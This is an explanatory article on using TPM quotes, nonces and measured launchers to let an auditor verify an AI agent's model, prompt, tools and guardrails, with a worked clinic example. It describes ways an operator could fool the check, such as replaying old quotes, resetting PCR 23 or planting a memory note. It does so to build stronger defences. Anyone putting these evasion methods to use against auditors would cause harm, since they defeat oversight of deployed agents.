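# Proving an AI agent's current configuration with a TPM quote and a reviewer's nonce

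## What the reviewer asks and the parts that answer

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools so it can search files, send messages or move money. Its behaviour depends on its configuration: the model weights, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before any request), the tool list, the policy or guardrail that blocks some actions, the decoding settings and the surrounding runtime software. The operator can change most of these in minutes, and outsiders usually have no way to notice.

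Suppose an operator tells an auditor that an agent runs the model, prompt, tool list and policy that the auditor approved in March. The reviewer, here the auditor, wants to know whether that configuration is on the machine today. Remote attestation is the branch of computer security that deals with such questions. In remote attestation, a machine produces signed evidence about the software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks it. Engineers developed the method for PCs and network equipment long before anyone ran AI agents.

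### Why the agent's own log cannot settle it

The obvious thing for a reviewer to ask for is a signed log, which relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bytes (32 for the common SHA-256 function), and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from some data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key made the signature and that the data have not changed since. If the agent's software logs each action, includes the previous entry's hash in the next one and signs the result, a reviewer can detect later edits.

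Signed logs do not expose entries that were false when the software wrote them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) grants that such records are useful, since an auditor can reconstruct from them what the runtime reported and check that each action had a valid authorisation. But the runtime fills in every field itself. If the operator swaps the approved model for a cheaper one and leaves in place the line of code that writes the old model's name into each entry, the signature still verifies and the hash chain is intact, but the log is wrong. A signature identifies the key that signed a record but does not show what state the machine was in at the time. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) bases its case for hardware evidence on this distinction, since the system under suspicion is also the one supplying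 the evidence.

Longer keys do not help. Adding a hash of the model file to each entry does not help either, because the suspect program would also compute that hash, and could simply copy the approved value from a text file. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, calls the same problem in routers and switches the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Malicious software on a device can subvert what the device does and also stop it from reporting that anything is wrong.

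The solution is for something else to record what the software is before the software runs, in a place it cannot later rewrite. Sokolov compares the agent's log to the logbook an aircraft's crew keeps, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an outside investigator opens.

### A register that software can extend but never set

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that holds keys and a set of registers apart from the machine's main software. It can be a separate chip or part of a processor's firmware, and cloud providers also supply virtual ones. A measurement is a hash of a component, taken before the machine uses the component. Measurements go into the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, and the TPM then computes

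PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || joins two strings of bytes end to end. Take a register that starts at zero, and extend it first with m, the hash of the model weights, and then with p, the hash of the system prompt. It now holds H(H(0 || m) || p). A different prompt would have given a different value, and so would the same two files in the opposite order. Once a wrong prompt has gone in, no further extension that anyone could practically compute brings the approved value back. For most PCRs only a restart returns the register to its starting value, and then the measuring has to begin again.

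The TPM does not read files itself, so another component has to supply its values, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. They count that component and the TPM together as the part of the machine that does the attesting. During an ordinary measured start-up, each stage hashes the next and extends the result into the TPM before launching that stage. The firmware measures the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the operating system's kernel. For an agent, the chain also has to reach the program that loads the weights, the prompt and the tool list. If any link supplies a false hash, the register holds a false value and the TPM will sign it like any other. Birkholz and colleagues therefore assume that the measuring part is isolated enough from the measured part that software cannot forge evidence about itself.

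A PCR value is only 32 bytes (with SHA-256) and may combine dozens or even thousands of measurements, which a reader can't recover from the value alone. So the machine also keeps an event log, a list of the measurements in order. The log can be an ordinary unprotected file, because a verifier can detect changes by applying the extend rule to the listed measurements and comparing the result with the PCR value. The verifier can then compare each entry with a reference value, the approved measurement for that component.

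The TPM reports register contents to a remote reader in a quote, a signed statement that includes a digest of selected PCRs and a few bytes that the caller supplies. Those bytes carry the nonce, an unpredictable, single-use value that the reviewer chooses in this method. The TPM signs the quote with an attestation key (AK), whose private half never leaves the TPM. The AK is restricted, so nobody can use it to sign outside data that imitates a TPM's own statement. A separate endorsement key (EK) is the TPM's long-term identity. The TPM's maker usually certifies the EK, and a verifier can use it to establish that an AK is held in a genuine TPM.

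### Who does what

The common vocabulary for the parties comes from RFC 9334, the RATS architecture document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards. The document doesn't prescribe a message format, so its roles fit an agent as well as a router.

| Role | Task | In the agent check |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machine that runs the agent, with its TPM |
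| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | Checking software that the reviewer runs, or that a party the reviewer trusts runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The reviewer |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | Usually the maker of the TPM or the machine, by means of a certificate |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the values for comparison | Whoever approved the agent configuration; software makers for firmware and operating system |

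One party may hold several roles. Birkholz and colleagues expressly allow the relying party and the verifier to sit on the same machine, where they need no protocol between them, and Fedorkow and colleagues draw them as a single box. Sokolov puts more emphasis on separating the two, in contrast to self-reports, where one software stack does everything. A reviewer with the skills to run the checks loses nothing by also acting as the verifier. But the operator should not be the verifier. If the operator runs the checking software and the reviewer only receives a green tick, the reviewer is again taking the operator's word.

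For network equipment, the manufacturer normally provides the reference values that measurements are compared with, because it wrote the software. But a manufacturer can't say which system prompt an auditor approved for an AI agent. The auditor must have kept the hash of that prompt or obtained it from someone other than the operator. Otherwise, the comparison shows only that the machine's configuration matches whatever the operator now calls approved.

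### The exchange in five steps

Before the exchange begins, the machine has started up, loaded the agent and extended the measurements into its PCRs. That may have happened weeks earlier.

1. The reviewer's verifier generates a random nonce, keeps a copy and sends it to the machine that runs the agent.
2. Software on that machine asks the TPM for a quote over the PCRs that hold the agent configuration, and passes the nonce along with the request.
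3. The TPM computes a digest of those PCRs as they stand at that moment, puts it into one structure with the nonce and signs the structure with the AK.
4. The machine sends back the quote, its signature, the event log and the certificate for the AK.
5. The verifier checks what it has received.

The operator's software carries the messages in steps 2 and 4, even though the reviewer has doubts about that software. It can delay the quote or refuse to send it, but it cannot make the quote look more favorable, because the TPM signs the quote internally and any later change breaks the signature.

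For the last step, Fedorkow and colleagues list the conditions under which the verifier should not trust the device. The signature may be wrong. The nonce in the quote may differ from the one the verifier sent, which points to a replay of an old quote. The event log may fail to reproduce the signed PCR values, or it may reproduce them but contain entries that do not match known good ones. The answer may also have taken longer than the verifier's policy permits. They allow the verifier to skip the event log if the PCR value is already on the list of good values.

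Their document covers routers, switches and firewalls but leaves out virtual machines and the continuous checking of running programs, both of which matter a good deal for agents. The message exchange works for an agent without change, but someone has to build a way to measure prompts and tools before the registers can provide the same assurance about their contents. Sokolov has run the exchange for agent records, though on an emulated TPM and with a placeholder digest in place of a real model's hash.

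### The same exchange without a nonce

Suppose the reviewer asks for a quote without supplying a nonce. On Monday the machine runs the approved configuration, and the operator requests a quote from the TPM and saves it with the event log. On Wednesday the operator edits the system prompt, removes the guardrail and restarts the machine. The new measurements change the PCR values. On Thursday the reviewer asks for evidence, and the operator sends the quote and event log saved on Monday.

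The signature is correct because a genuine TPM made it with a genuine AK. The event log reproduces the signed PCR values, and every entry matches its reference value. The verifier therefore approves a configuration that stopped running the day before. The old quote will keep passing these checks for as long as the key and the reference values stay the same.

If the reviewer sends a fresh nonce on Thursday, Monday's quote will not contain it, and pasting it into that quote will make the signature fail. If the operator asks the TPM for a new quote with the new nonce, the TPM signs Thursday's register values, which show the edited prompt and the missing guardrail. The nonce must be unpredictable because an operator who guessed it on Monday could have had the TPM sign it then. The operator can still restart the machine with the approved configuration before answering, and the quote will then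 be true at the moment of signing.

All this depends on the verifier checking that the nonce in the quote matches the one it sent. Sokolov found that two TPM schemes in Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, omitted this check.

### Signer, state and time

The reviewer needs to confirm that the signer is genuine, the state is approved, and the answer is current. Evidence can satisfy any two of these requirements and still fail the third.

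An operator can generate an ordinary key in software, write out a quote with the approved PCR digest and Thursday's nonce, and sign it with that key. The digest and nonce will both match, so the reviewer can detect the forgery only from the AK's certificate or its absence. A quote from a genuine TPM can also mislead if the TPM is in the wrong machine. Fedorkow and colleagues describe a compromised device that passes the verifier's request to a healthy one and returns the healthy one's quote as its own. They defend against this by requiring the AK's certificate to name the same device as the certificate the machine uses to identify itself on the connection. An operator with one server set up for inspection and another for customers could attempt the same thing, so the reviewer has to know which machine serves the agent.

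A genuine and current quote may well show that the prompt has changed, which is what the check is meant to detect. But a mismatch with the reference values does not prove bad faith. A verifier uses these values to classify a machine's state as known good, known bad or unknown, and a routine operating system update can move a machine into the unknown group. The reviewer needs a rule for such cases before they come up.

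A quote proves only in a limited sense that the configuration is current. If the nonce matches, the TPM signed the quote after the verifier generated the nonce and before the verifier received the answer. Birkholz and colleagues call this date "rough" because it applies to the signing, not to the underlying measurements. On a server that has been up for six weeks, the hash of the system prompt may be six weeks old, and the quote shows that the register still held it when the TPM signed. If the operator has since changed the prompt in memory and nothing measured the change, the register will not reflect it. The configuration can also change a second after the TPM signs, so a reviewer who needs assurance over a whole month has to ask more than once, at times the operator cannot predict.

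## Measuring the agent's configuration into registers

A register can reveal a change in data only if a program hashed that data and extended the hash into the register. On an ordinary Linux server, measured boot covers software up to the kernel, but not an agent's system prompt. Whoever sets up the check therefore has to choose which files to measure, which program hashes them and which register records the result.

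The running example is an invented clinic whose agent handles repeat prescriptions. The agent uses an open-weight model (one whose weight files anyone can download) on the clinic's own server. It reads a patient's record and either sends the refill to a pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. Its system prompt requires it to pass every opioid request to a doctor. An auditor approved this configuration and wants to know whether the clinic still runs it.

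### What counts as configuration

An item belongs in the inventory if changing it could change what the agent does and no other measurement would show the change. If the developers built the prompt into the runtime image, for example, the image's hash already covers it.

| Item | What to hash | Effect of a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every weight file in a fixed order, with the tokenizer and model settings | One altered number, or a conversion to lower precision, gives a new hash |
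| Adapter (extra weights that adjust a model for a task) | The adapter file | The adapter's hash changes and the base model's does not |
| System prompt | The exact text, before the program inserts dates or patient names | A deleted comma gives a new hash |
| Tool list and permissions | Names, descriptions, parameters, addresses and limits | A refill limit raised from 30 to 90 days gives a new hash; new code on a remote tool's server does not |
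| Policy or guardrail | The rule file, and the weights of any model that enforces it | One relaxed rule gives a new hash |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, length limit, sampling method | A temperature of 0.3 in place of 0.2 gives a new hash |
| Runtime image | The disk or container image with the agent program and its libraries | A routine security patch gives a new hash even if the agent behaves as before |

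A hash does not show the size of a change. Deleting a blank line from the clinic's prompt and deleting the opioid rule both produce an unfamiliar value. To find out which happened, the auditor has to ask for the new prompt and check that its hash matches the recorded value.

The measurement needs to cover any adapters as well as the base model. An operator can retrain the agent with an adapter without changing the base model's files, so a check that covers only those files will still pass. Large models come as several files, so the measuring program can hash each one, list the hashes in a fixed order and use the hash of that list as the measurement of the whole model.

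How much of the decoding settings to record depends on what the auditor wants. A hash of the settings file is enough to detect that somebody raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Sokolov points out that an auditor who wants to rerun a recorded request and get the same output also needs the measurement to include the state of the random-number generator when generation starts, and that the seed alone is enough only if the generator restarts from it under a fixed algorithm. The numerical software and hardware must also stay the same, because parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

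### One written form for each structured file

A hash depends on exact bytes, and different strings of bytes can mean the same thing. Tool lists are often in JSON, a text format of named fields where the order of the fields and the spacing between them don't affect the meaning. If a program re-saves the clinic's tool list with the fields in alphabetical order, the hash changes even though the agent behaves as before. The auditor gets a false alarm, and after a few of these may stop investigating them.

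The measuring program can avoid this by first putting the file into a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the same content. It sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, does something similar when a user logs in. Before measuring the user's record, it removes the secret, privileged, status and signature sections, so that a new password does not alter the measurement, and writes the rest as canonical JSON. The clinic could likewise remove the pharmacy server's access tokens, which it has to replace regularly, but it must keep the server's address and the limits on each tool.

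If a configuration file repeats a field, the measuring program and the agent may read different values. Suppose the tool list gives the refill limit twice, first as 30 days and then as 90. If the measuring program keeps the first value and the agent's JSON reader keeps the last, the auditor approves 30 days while the agent applies 90. The measuring program should reject files with repeated fields. For files it accepts, it should give the agent the canonical bytes it hashed instead of the original file.

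A system prompt should be hashed as its exact bytes, with no need for a canonical form. The model receives every character, including line breaks, and any of them can affect its output.

Putting a label in front of each value before measuring it also prevents anyone from presenting a hash recorded for one kind of item as the hash of another. For example, systemd measures a machine's identity as the text "machine-id:" followed by the identifier, and uses other labels for file systems and disk images.

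### When the model runs on someone else's servers

If the clinic used a hosted model, its server would have no weights to hash. The launcher could measure the model's name, the provider's address and the settings sent with each request. The provider could replace the weights, compress the model or put its own instructions before the clinic's prompt without changing any register in the clinic's TPM. The evidence would show only that the clinic had configured the agent to request a model of that name at that address.

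A dated model name is better to record than one that means "the newest version", because the provider has promised not to change what a dated name refers to. But the clinic's TPM provides no evidence that the provider keeps this promise.

An administrator can redirect a provider's address to another machine with one line in a local settings file. The encrypted connection will normally fail because the other machine lacks the provider's certificate, but it will succeed if the administrator has also added their own certificate authority to the server's trusted list. The measured runtime image should therefore include both that list and the address settings.

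Evidence about hosted weights has to come from the provider's machines. Sokolov mentions that a TPM could be combined with GPUs that can attest to their own state, or with cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output. The same limit applies to remote tools, because the clinic can measure the description of the pharmacy's ordering tool but not the code that runs when the agent calls it.

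### A launcher that measures before it loads

If an agent extends its own hashes into the TPM, they are no more reliable than hashes it writes in its own log, because a modified agent could extend the approved hashes and then load a different prompt.

A separate program, the launcher, therefore has to do the measuring before the agent starts. For each file, it does the following:

1. It reads the file into memory.
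2. It hashes those bytes and writes the hash to the event log.
3. It extends the hash into the register.
4. It passes the same bytes to the agent.

The last step matters because, if the launcher hashes a file on disk and the agent then reopens it, somebody can replace the file in between.

A modified launcher could also extend approved hashes and load something else, so an earlier stage of the start-up has to measure the launcher. The auditor then has to check the boot registers as well as the agent's register. On many Linux machines, the GRUB boot loader records every file it reads, including the kernel, in PCR 9. GRUB does not read a launcher stored on the ordinary system disk, so PCR 9 does not cover it.

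One way to include it is to use a unified kernel image (UKI), a single file that contains the kernel, its start-up options and the initrd, a small temporary file system that Linux uses before it opens the main disk. systemd's boot code measures each part of the UKI into PCR 11 before it starts the kernel. According to UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of which Linux software uses which register, these values are easy to calculate in advance because they depend only on the file's fixed contents. If the clinic puts its launcher in the initrd, PCR 11 covers it. Start-up options typed in by hand go into PCR 12, so an option that skips the launcher would change that register's value.

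The launcher can also be stored on a read-only disk image protected by dm-verity, a Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over an image's blocks. The hash at the top, called the root hash, covers the entire image, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it. systemd's *Changes with 260* (2026) describes a new register into which various systemd components measure such images when loading them. Each entry contains the root hash and identifies the keys that signed it.

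The dm-verity method also suits model weights. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. Hashing that much data at one gigabyte per second takes more than two minutes, and the server may not have enough spare memory to hold the hashed copy until the agent loads it. With dm-verity, the launcher measures only the root hash, and the kernel rejects any block altered afterwards.

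Measured start-up does not stop an administrator from logging in later and starting a second, unmeasured agent. The approved system has to prevent that itself. Version 261 of systemd added a setting that lets only programs on a signed and verified dm-verity file system run. An approved interpreter such as Python could probably still run an unapproved script, so the clinic would also need to restrict logins.

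There is little practical evidence for this part of the method. The checking program reported a mismatch when Sokolov extended a different placeholder digest into PCR 3 of the emulated TPM, but no launcher ever hashed a model file.

### Linux's existing tool for measuring files

Sokolov names the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) as the existing way to measure a real model file. IMA hashes files when programs open or run them, before the programs receive the contents. It writes each file's hash and path to a log and extends PCR 10, so a rewritten log would not match the register. A policy determines which files IMA covers, and the clinic's policy would need to include the weights, the prompt and the tool list.

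With IMA, the clinic would not have to write its own measuring code. The kernel does the hashing, and the boot registers already cover the kernel. IMA can also record the agent's program file and libraries as they load, including a launcher on the ordinary system disk.

However, PCR 10 combines every file the policy covers, in the order programs open them. On a busy server this order varies from one start to the next, so nobody can calculate the approved register value in advance. UAPI Group recommends that if a machine releases a secret only when a register holds a particular value, that register should contain only items known beforehand. It allows a register used for remote attestation to contain almost anything, as long as a log records it, because the register serves to validate the log. PCR 10 is the second kind, so the auditor would have to search the log for the clinic's three files.

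IMA also hashes files exactly as they are on disk, so a reordered tool list will cause a false alarm. It does not cover a prompt that the agent fetches from a database or over the network. A launcher can handle both cases, and it can put the agent's hashes in a register of their own.

### Choosing a register

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft from the industry body that defines TPMs, requires at least 24 PCRs. The table combines the specification's reset rules with the Linux uses that the UAPI Group lists for PCRs 0 to 15.

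| PCR | Usual contents | Can ordinary software reset it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Firmware and its settings, boot loader, partition table, Secure Boot state | No |
| 8–9 | GRUB's commands and the files it reads; PCR 9 also covers some initrds | No |
| 10 | IMA's log | No |
| 11–13 | Kernel image and boot phases; start-up options and credentials; system extensions | No |
| 14 | Keys and hashes that the machine's owner has chosen to trust | No |
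| 15 | Disk-encryption key, machine identity, file systems | No |
| 16 | Debugging | Yes |
| 17–22 | A special secure launch that can take place after start-up | No, and it cannot extend them either |
| 23 | Applications | Yes |

PCR 23 is unsuitable for measuring an agent's configuration, despite its official label of "Application Specific", because a program can reset it to zero at any time. The clinic's administrator could run the agent with an edited prompt, reset PCR 23 and then extend it with the approved hashes in the approved order. The register would hold the approved value, and the TPM would sign it. The administrator could do the same with PCR 16. To reset PCRs 0 to 15, the administrator has to restart the machine, which then goes through the measured boot and the launcher again.

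Other programs already use many of the remaining registers. UAPI Group describes common practice and does not claim to assign ownership of registers, but warns that sharing one is likely to cause problems, especially if the programs keep separate logs.

The only long-standing user of PCR 14 in the list is shim, a small program that lets many Linux distributions start under Secure Boot. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes shim's entries in PCR 14 as the lists of keys and hashes that the owner has allowed or blocked, along with a related setting. Since version 261, systemd also extends the word "os-separator" into PCRs 0–7, 9 and 12–14 early in start-up, to mark where the firmware's measurements end. That version reached Debian's unstable branch in June 2026, according to Debian's *systemd boot efi amd64 signed 261+1 changelog* (2026). PCR 14 is therefore free only on a machine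 that does not use shim and either has a version of systemd older than 261 or does not use systemd's measured start-up. The running example assumes that the clinic's server is such a machine.

A machine that starts a UKI without GRUB may have PCR 8 free, because GRUB is the only listed user of that register and the separator isn't measured into it. A register that already holds an entry is also acceptable if the entry is stable, since the launcher's first extend then starts from a known value instead of zero.

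### Extra registers in the TPM's permanent memory

Poettering (2024) wrote in *Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd* that there are too few PCRs and that all the available ones already have a use. Poettering's solution uses the TPM's non-volatile memory, which software can divide into small slots called NV indexes. One type of index works like a PCR because software can change it only by extending it. systemd calls these indexes NvPCRs, and its measuring tool has been able to extend them by name since version 259.

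The clinic could define an NvPCR for its agent in a short file giving its name, index number and hash algorithm. However, the TPM has limited space for these indexes. The Trusted Computing Group's draft requires room for at least 68 indexes with 11,026 bytes of data in total, and other software needs some of that space. Since version 261, systemd creates NvPCRs in order of priority and skips the least important ones when space runs out. A launcher that depends on an NvPCR should not start the agent if the index is missing.

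Anyone with access to the TPM can delete an NV index and create it again, which would reintroduce the weakness of PCR 23. systemd guards against this by extending a hash of each index's public attributes into PCR 9 and by allowing the first write to an index only from the initrd. The TPM will reject the first write to an index that is recreated later under the same rules. If the new rules are looser, the index's attributes will no longer match the hash in PCR 9.

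A PCR quote does not cover the contents of an NvPCR. PCR 9 identifies the index but does not change when the launcher later extends it. The auditor has to request a separate signed statement, and tpm2-tools' *tpm2_nvcertify(1)* describes a command for this. The command also accepts caller-supplied data, so the auditor's nonce can go into both statements. However, the TPM signs them at different times, and the configuration could change in between. An ordinary PCR avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use one if one is free.

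### The clinic's register, step by step

Let m be the hash of the clinic's model, p the hash of its system prompt and t the hash of its tool list in canonical form. A real deployment would extend the policy, the decoding settings and any adapter in the same way, but three items are enough to show the arithmetic.

A TPM can keep a separate set of PCRs, called a bank, for each hash function it supports. H is the hash function of the bank in use, and 0 stands for a string of zero bytes as long as one hash. PCR 14 starts at R₀ = 0, and the launcher then extends the three hashes in order:

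R₁ = H(0 || m)

R₂ = H(R₁ || p) = H(H(0 || m) || p)

R₃ = H(R₂ || t) = H(H(H(0 || m) || p) || t)

R₃ is the value that the auditor expects. Anyone who has the three approved files can calculate it without touching the clinic's server.

Now suppose the clinic deletes the opioid rule from the prompt, and the edited prompt has the hash p′. After a restart, the launcher again produces R₁, because the model is the same. The next extend gives H(R₁ || p′) instead of R₂, and the last one gives

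H(H(H(0 || m) || p′) || t)

The tool list has not changed, but the final value differs from R₃ because each step takes in the result of the one before.

Order has the same effect. If the launcher measures the prompt before the model, the register ends at

H(H(H(0 || p) || m) || t)

which also differs from R₃, although all three files are the approved ones. A launcher that loads files in parallel and extends each hash as it becomes ready will therefore cause false alarms. It should finish the hashing first and then extend the results in a fixed order.

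The event log shows which of these happened. After the prompt edit, it lists m, p′ and t, and comparing them with the approved hashes shows that the prompt changed.

If PCR 14 already holds a stable value s when the launcher starts, s replaces 0 in every line. The systemd command-line tool hashes the text it receives, so if the launcher gives it a label followed by p, it extends the register with the hash of that text instead of p. The auditor has to calculate the expected value the same way.

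### Prompts, skills and memory that change while the agent runs

R₃ reflects the configuration at launch, but many agents change afterward. They save notes to a memory store, users install skills (packages of instructions and code for particular tasks), and an operator may reload the prompt without a restart.

The simplest policy is to forbid such changes and require a restart for every edit. This is reasonable for the clinic's prompt and tool list, which should rarely change.

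If the configuration has to change during operation, the launcher can stay active and extend the register with each new item before the agent uses it. If the clinic installs a skill with hash k, the register moves from R₃ to H(R₃ || k). Nobody could have predicted that value at approval time, so the auditor has to rely on the log. The value of systemd's record of logins is also hard to predict, because it depends on which users log in and in what order. systemd measures each user only once per start-up because repeated entries would make the value even harder to predict.

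Removing the skill does not bring back R₃. The launcher has to extend the register with a second entry that records the removal, and the auditor works out what is currently installed by reading the log from the beginning. So a prompt swapped on Tuesday and restored on Wednesday is still visible on Thursday, unless somebody restarts the machine.

The agent should be able to load prompts and skills only through the launcher. If the agent's own program reloads the prompt and reports the change, the check again depends on the agent reporting truthfully. The log also needs a lock so that it matches the quote. systemd locks its log file during each measurement, and its manual advises programs that collect a quote to hold a shared lock. Without one, a register could be extended between reading the log and collecting the quote, and accurate evidence would fail the check.

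The agent's memory is harder to include. An agent that saves one note a minute would add 1,440 entries a day, each requiring a write to a PCR. Some TPMs keep PCRs in storage that wears out with repeated writing, though the Trusted Computing Group recommends against that design for this reason. The notes may also contain patients' details, and the auditor has no approved value to compare them with.

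Leaving the agent's memory out of the measurement may be more sensible, but then the reviewer has to state in the approval that the check doesn't cover it. A saved note claiming that a doctor has approved all opioid refills could have the same effect as deleting the rule from the prompt, but PCR 14 would still hold R₃.

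## What a TPM 2.0 quote contains

After the clinic's launcher has run, PCR 14 should hold the approved value, R₃, and the auditor needs a quote to check that it does. TPM 2.0, the current generation of TPMs, produces quotes with the TPM2_Quote command. A quote has a fixed set of fields, some of which are easy to misread.

### The command and its answer

Software on the clinic's server passes four things to the TPM:

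- the AK that will sign, with the password or other authorisation the key requires
- the qualifying data, a few dozen bytes at most, which carry the auditor's nonce
- a signature scheme, meaning a signing algorithm and a hash function
- a PCR selection, which names a bank and the registers to cover

The TPM reads the register values itself, so the software cannot supply them. The software also has little control over the signing scheme. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a restricted signing key must have its own scheme, and the TPM returns an error if the request names a different one.

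The command returns an attestation structure and a signature, as listed in *Quote_Out* in wolfSSL's documentation of a TPM programming library. The structure's type is TPMS_ATTEST, and the TPM returns it with a two-byte length in front. The signature does not cover those two bytes, so a verifier that hashes them along with the structure will reject every genuine quote.

A quote request can fail even when nothing is wrong. A quote reports the TPM's clock, and this can require a write to the TPM's permanent memory. In the reference code that accompanies the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), the quote command returns an error if that memory is unavailable or if the TPM is limiting writes to protect it from wear. The auditor should therefore allow the clinic to retry, within a time limit.

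A caller can also run the command without naming a signing key. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026), the 2019 specification lets a TPM either always return an error, as the reference code does, or fill in the structure and leave it unsigned. A future version may allow only the unsigned structure. A verifier must therefore treat an empty signature as a failed one, even if the structure looks correct.

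### Why the operator cannot have a forged quote signed

The Rust documentation site Docs.rs lists the structure's seven top-level fields in order: magic, type, qualifiedSigner, extraData, clockInfo, firmwareVersion and attested. In a quote, the attested field contains the PCR selection and the PCR digest.

The magic field always holds the four bytes ff 54 43 47, the last three of which spell "TCG" in ASCII. Anyone can write these bytes, so they prove nothing unless the AK is restricted.

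Suppose the clinic writes out a false structure with the approved PCR digest and the auditor's nonce, and tries to get a genuine TPM key to sign it. An ordinary signing key would do so, because it signs any hash that software supplies. A restricted key does not sign a hash that the TPM did not compute. To have the AK sign outside data, the clinic has to go through these steps:

1. The software sends the data itself to the TPM.
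2. The TPM hashes the data and checks whether it begins with the magic bytes.
3. If it does not, the TPM returns the hash with a ticket, a code that only this TPM can produce.
4. The software presents the hash and the ticket, and the AK signs.

The false structure begins with the magic bytes, so the TPM does not issue a usable ticket for it. If the clinic changes the first byte to get around this, the AK will sign the altered structure, but the verifier will find the wrong magic value. Commands such as TPM2_Quote build their structures inside the TPM and put the correct value at the start.

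The verifier must check both the magic field and that the key is restricted. If it ignores the magic field, the clinic can use the altered structure. If it accepts an unrestricted key, the clinic can have that key sign a false structure with the magic bytes intact. The key's public area, which also contains the public key, lists the restriction as an attribute. The quote has no field for this attribute, so the verifier needs other trustworthy evidence of it.

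The type field distinguishes a quote from the other statements an AK can sign, which can certify another key, report the TPM's time or report an audit of past commands. These statements also use the TPMS_ATTEST structure, but their last field has a different format from a quote's. A quote has the type value 80 18, and a verifier that expects a quote should reject any other value.

### The signer's name and the caller's bytes

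The qualifiedSigner field holds the AK's qualified name, which identifies the AK and its position among the TPM's keys. Every TPM key has a name, which consists of the hash function's identifier followed by a hash of the key's public area. The TPM computes a key's qualified name by hashing the parent key's qualified name together with the key's own name. Anyone who knows the AK's public area and its parents can calculate the expected value.

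*TPM2 Quote*, a page of notes on the format from broken-by-design.fr, describes this field as the name of the AK, but the reference code puts the AK's qualified name there. A verifier that compares the field with the ordinary name will find a mismatch in every genuine quote.

The auditor can use qualifiedSigner to confirm that the key is where they expect it to be, which also helps them interpret the reset counts. The signature and the AK's certificate have to establish who signed, because a forger can copy a matching qualifiedSigner value into their own structure.

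The extraData field contains the caller's qualifying data. The TPM copies the bytes in without interpreting them, and the signature covers them. If they equal the auditor's nonce, and that nonce was unpredictable and had not been used before, the quote is not a replay.

The field has a size limit. Trusted Computing Group gives its data type the size of a hash with a two-byte algorithm number, although the caller need not put such a number there. The limit therefore depends on the longest hash that the TPM supports:

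| Longest hash the TPM supports | Most bytes the caller can supply |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 34 |
| SHA-384 | 50 |
| SHA-512 | 66 |

A 32-byte nonce fits on all three, but there may not be room for the auditor to add a name and a date in plain text.

### Clock, counts and firmware

The clockInfo field has four parts.

The first, clock, is the number of milliseconds for which the TPM has had power. It keeps its value across restarts, and the machine's owner can move it forward but not back. A verifier can use it to put two quotes from the same TPM in order and estimate how long the TPM was switched on between them, but cannot read a calendar date from it.

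The second, resetCount, goes up by one at each full restart of the TPM. The third, restartCount, counts lesser interruptions since the last full restart, such as sleep and hibernation. A machine coming out of hibernation can set its PCRs back to their starting values without increasing resetCount, so an auditor who wants to know whether this could have happened to PCR 14 between two quotes has to compare both counts.

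The last part, safe, is a flag that is "yes" if the TPM cannot have reported a higher clock value before. The TPM saves its clock only at intervals, so after a sudden power cut it may resume from an older value. The flag then stays at "no" until the clock has passed any value it could have reported earlier. While the flag is "no", a verifier should not use clock to order quotes.

The firmwareVersion field holds a 64-bit value whose meaning the TPM's maker defines. It is the only field in the quote that describes the TPM's own software. If the maker announces a flaw in one version's signing code, the auditor can use this field to check whether the clinic's TPM runs that version.

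broken-by-design.fr (2022) published a decoded quote with typical contents. Its clock value is 313,399,693 milliseconds, or about three days and fifteen hours powered on. The resetCount is 24, the restartCount is 0 and the safe flag is 1. The extraData field holds the eight ASCII bytes "Ian12345", which are adequate for testing the command but useless as a nonce. The first half of the firmware version is 20191023 in hexadecimal, apparently a date.

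### One digest for nine registers

In the running example, the auditor asks for the boot registers, PCRs 0 to 7, and the agent's register, PCR 14. The quote's pcrSelect field lists the registers it covers. Its pcrDigest field holds a single hash of their values, joined end to end in order of register number.

If a₀ to a₇ are the values of PCRs 0 to 7, then

pcrDigest = H(a₀ || a₁ || a₂ || a₃ || a₄ || a₅ || a₆ || a₇ || R₃)

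The hash takes nine 32-byte values, or 288 bytes, and produces a 32-byte digest. The digest would be the same length if the auditor asked for all 24 registers, which helps keep the small processor's statements short. The TPM reads the registers within a single command, so no extend can happen partway through.

But the auditor cannot recover R₃ from the digest. If the clinic edits its system prompt, PCR 14 changes and so does pcrDigest. If the clinic updates its firmware and leaves the agent alone, pcrDigest also changes, and the auditor cannot tell from the digest which change occurred. The clinic therefore has to send the quote with the nine PCR values or an event log from which the auditor can calculate them. The auditor joins the nine values, hashes them and compares the result with pcrDigest. If they match, the values are the ones in the TPM, and the auditor can examine PCR 14 separately.

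The auditor can do without them only when all nine values are known in advance. The auditor can then calculate the expected digest and compare it with the one in the quote. After a firmware update, this isn't possible until somebody works out the new values.

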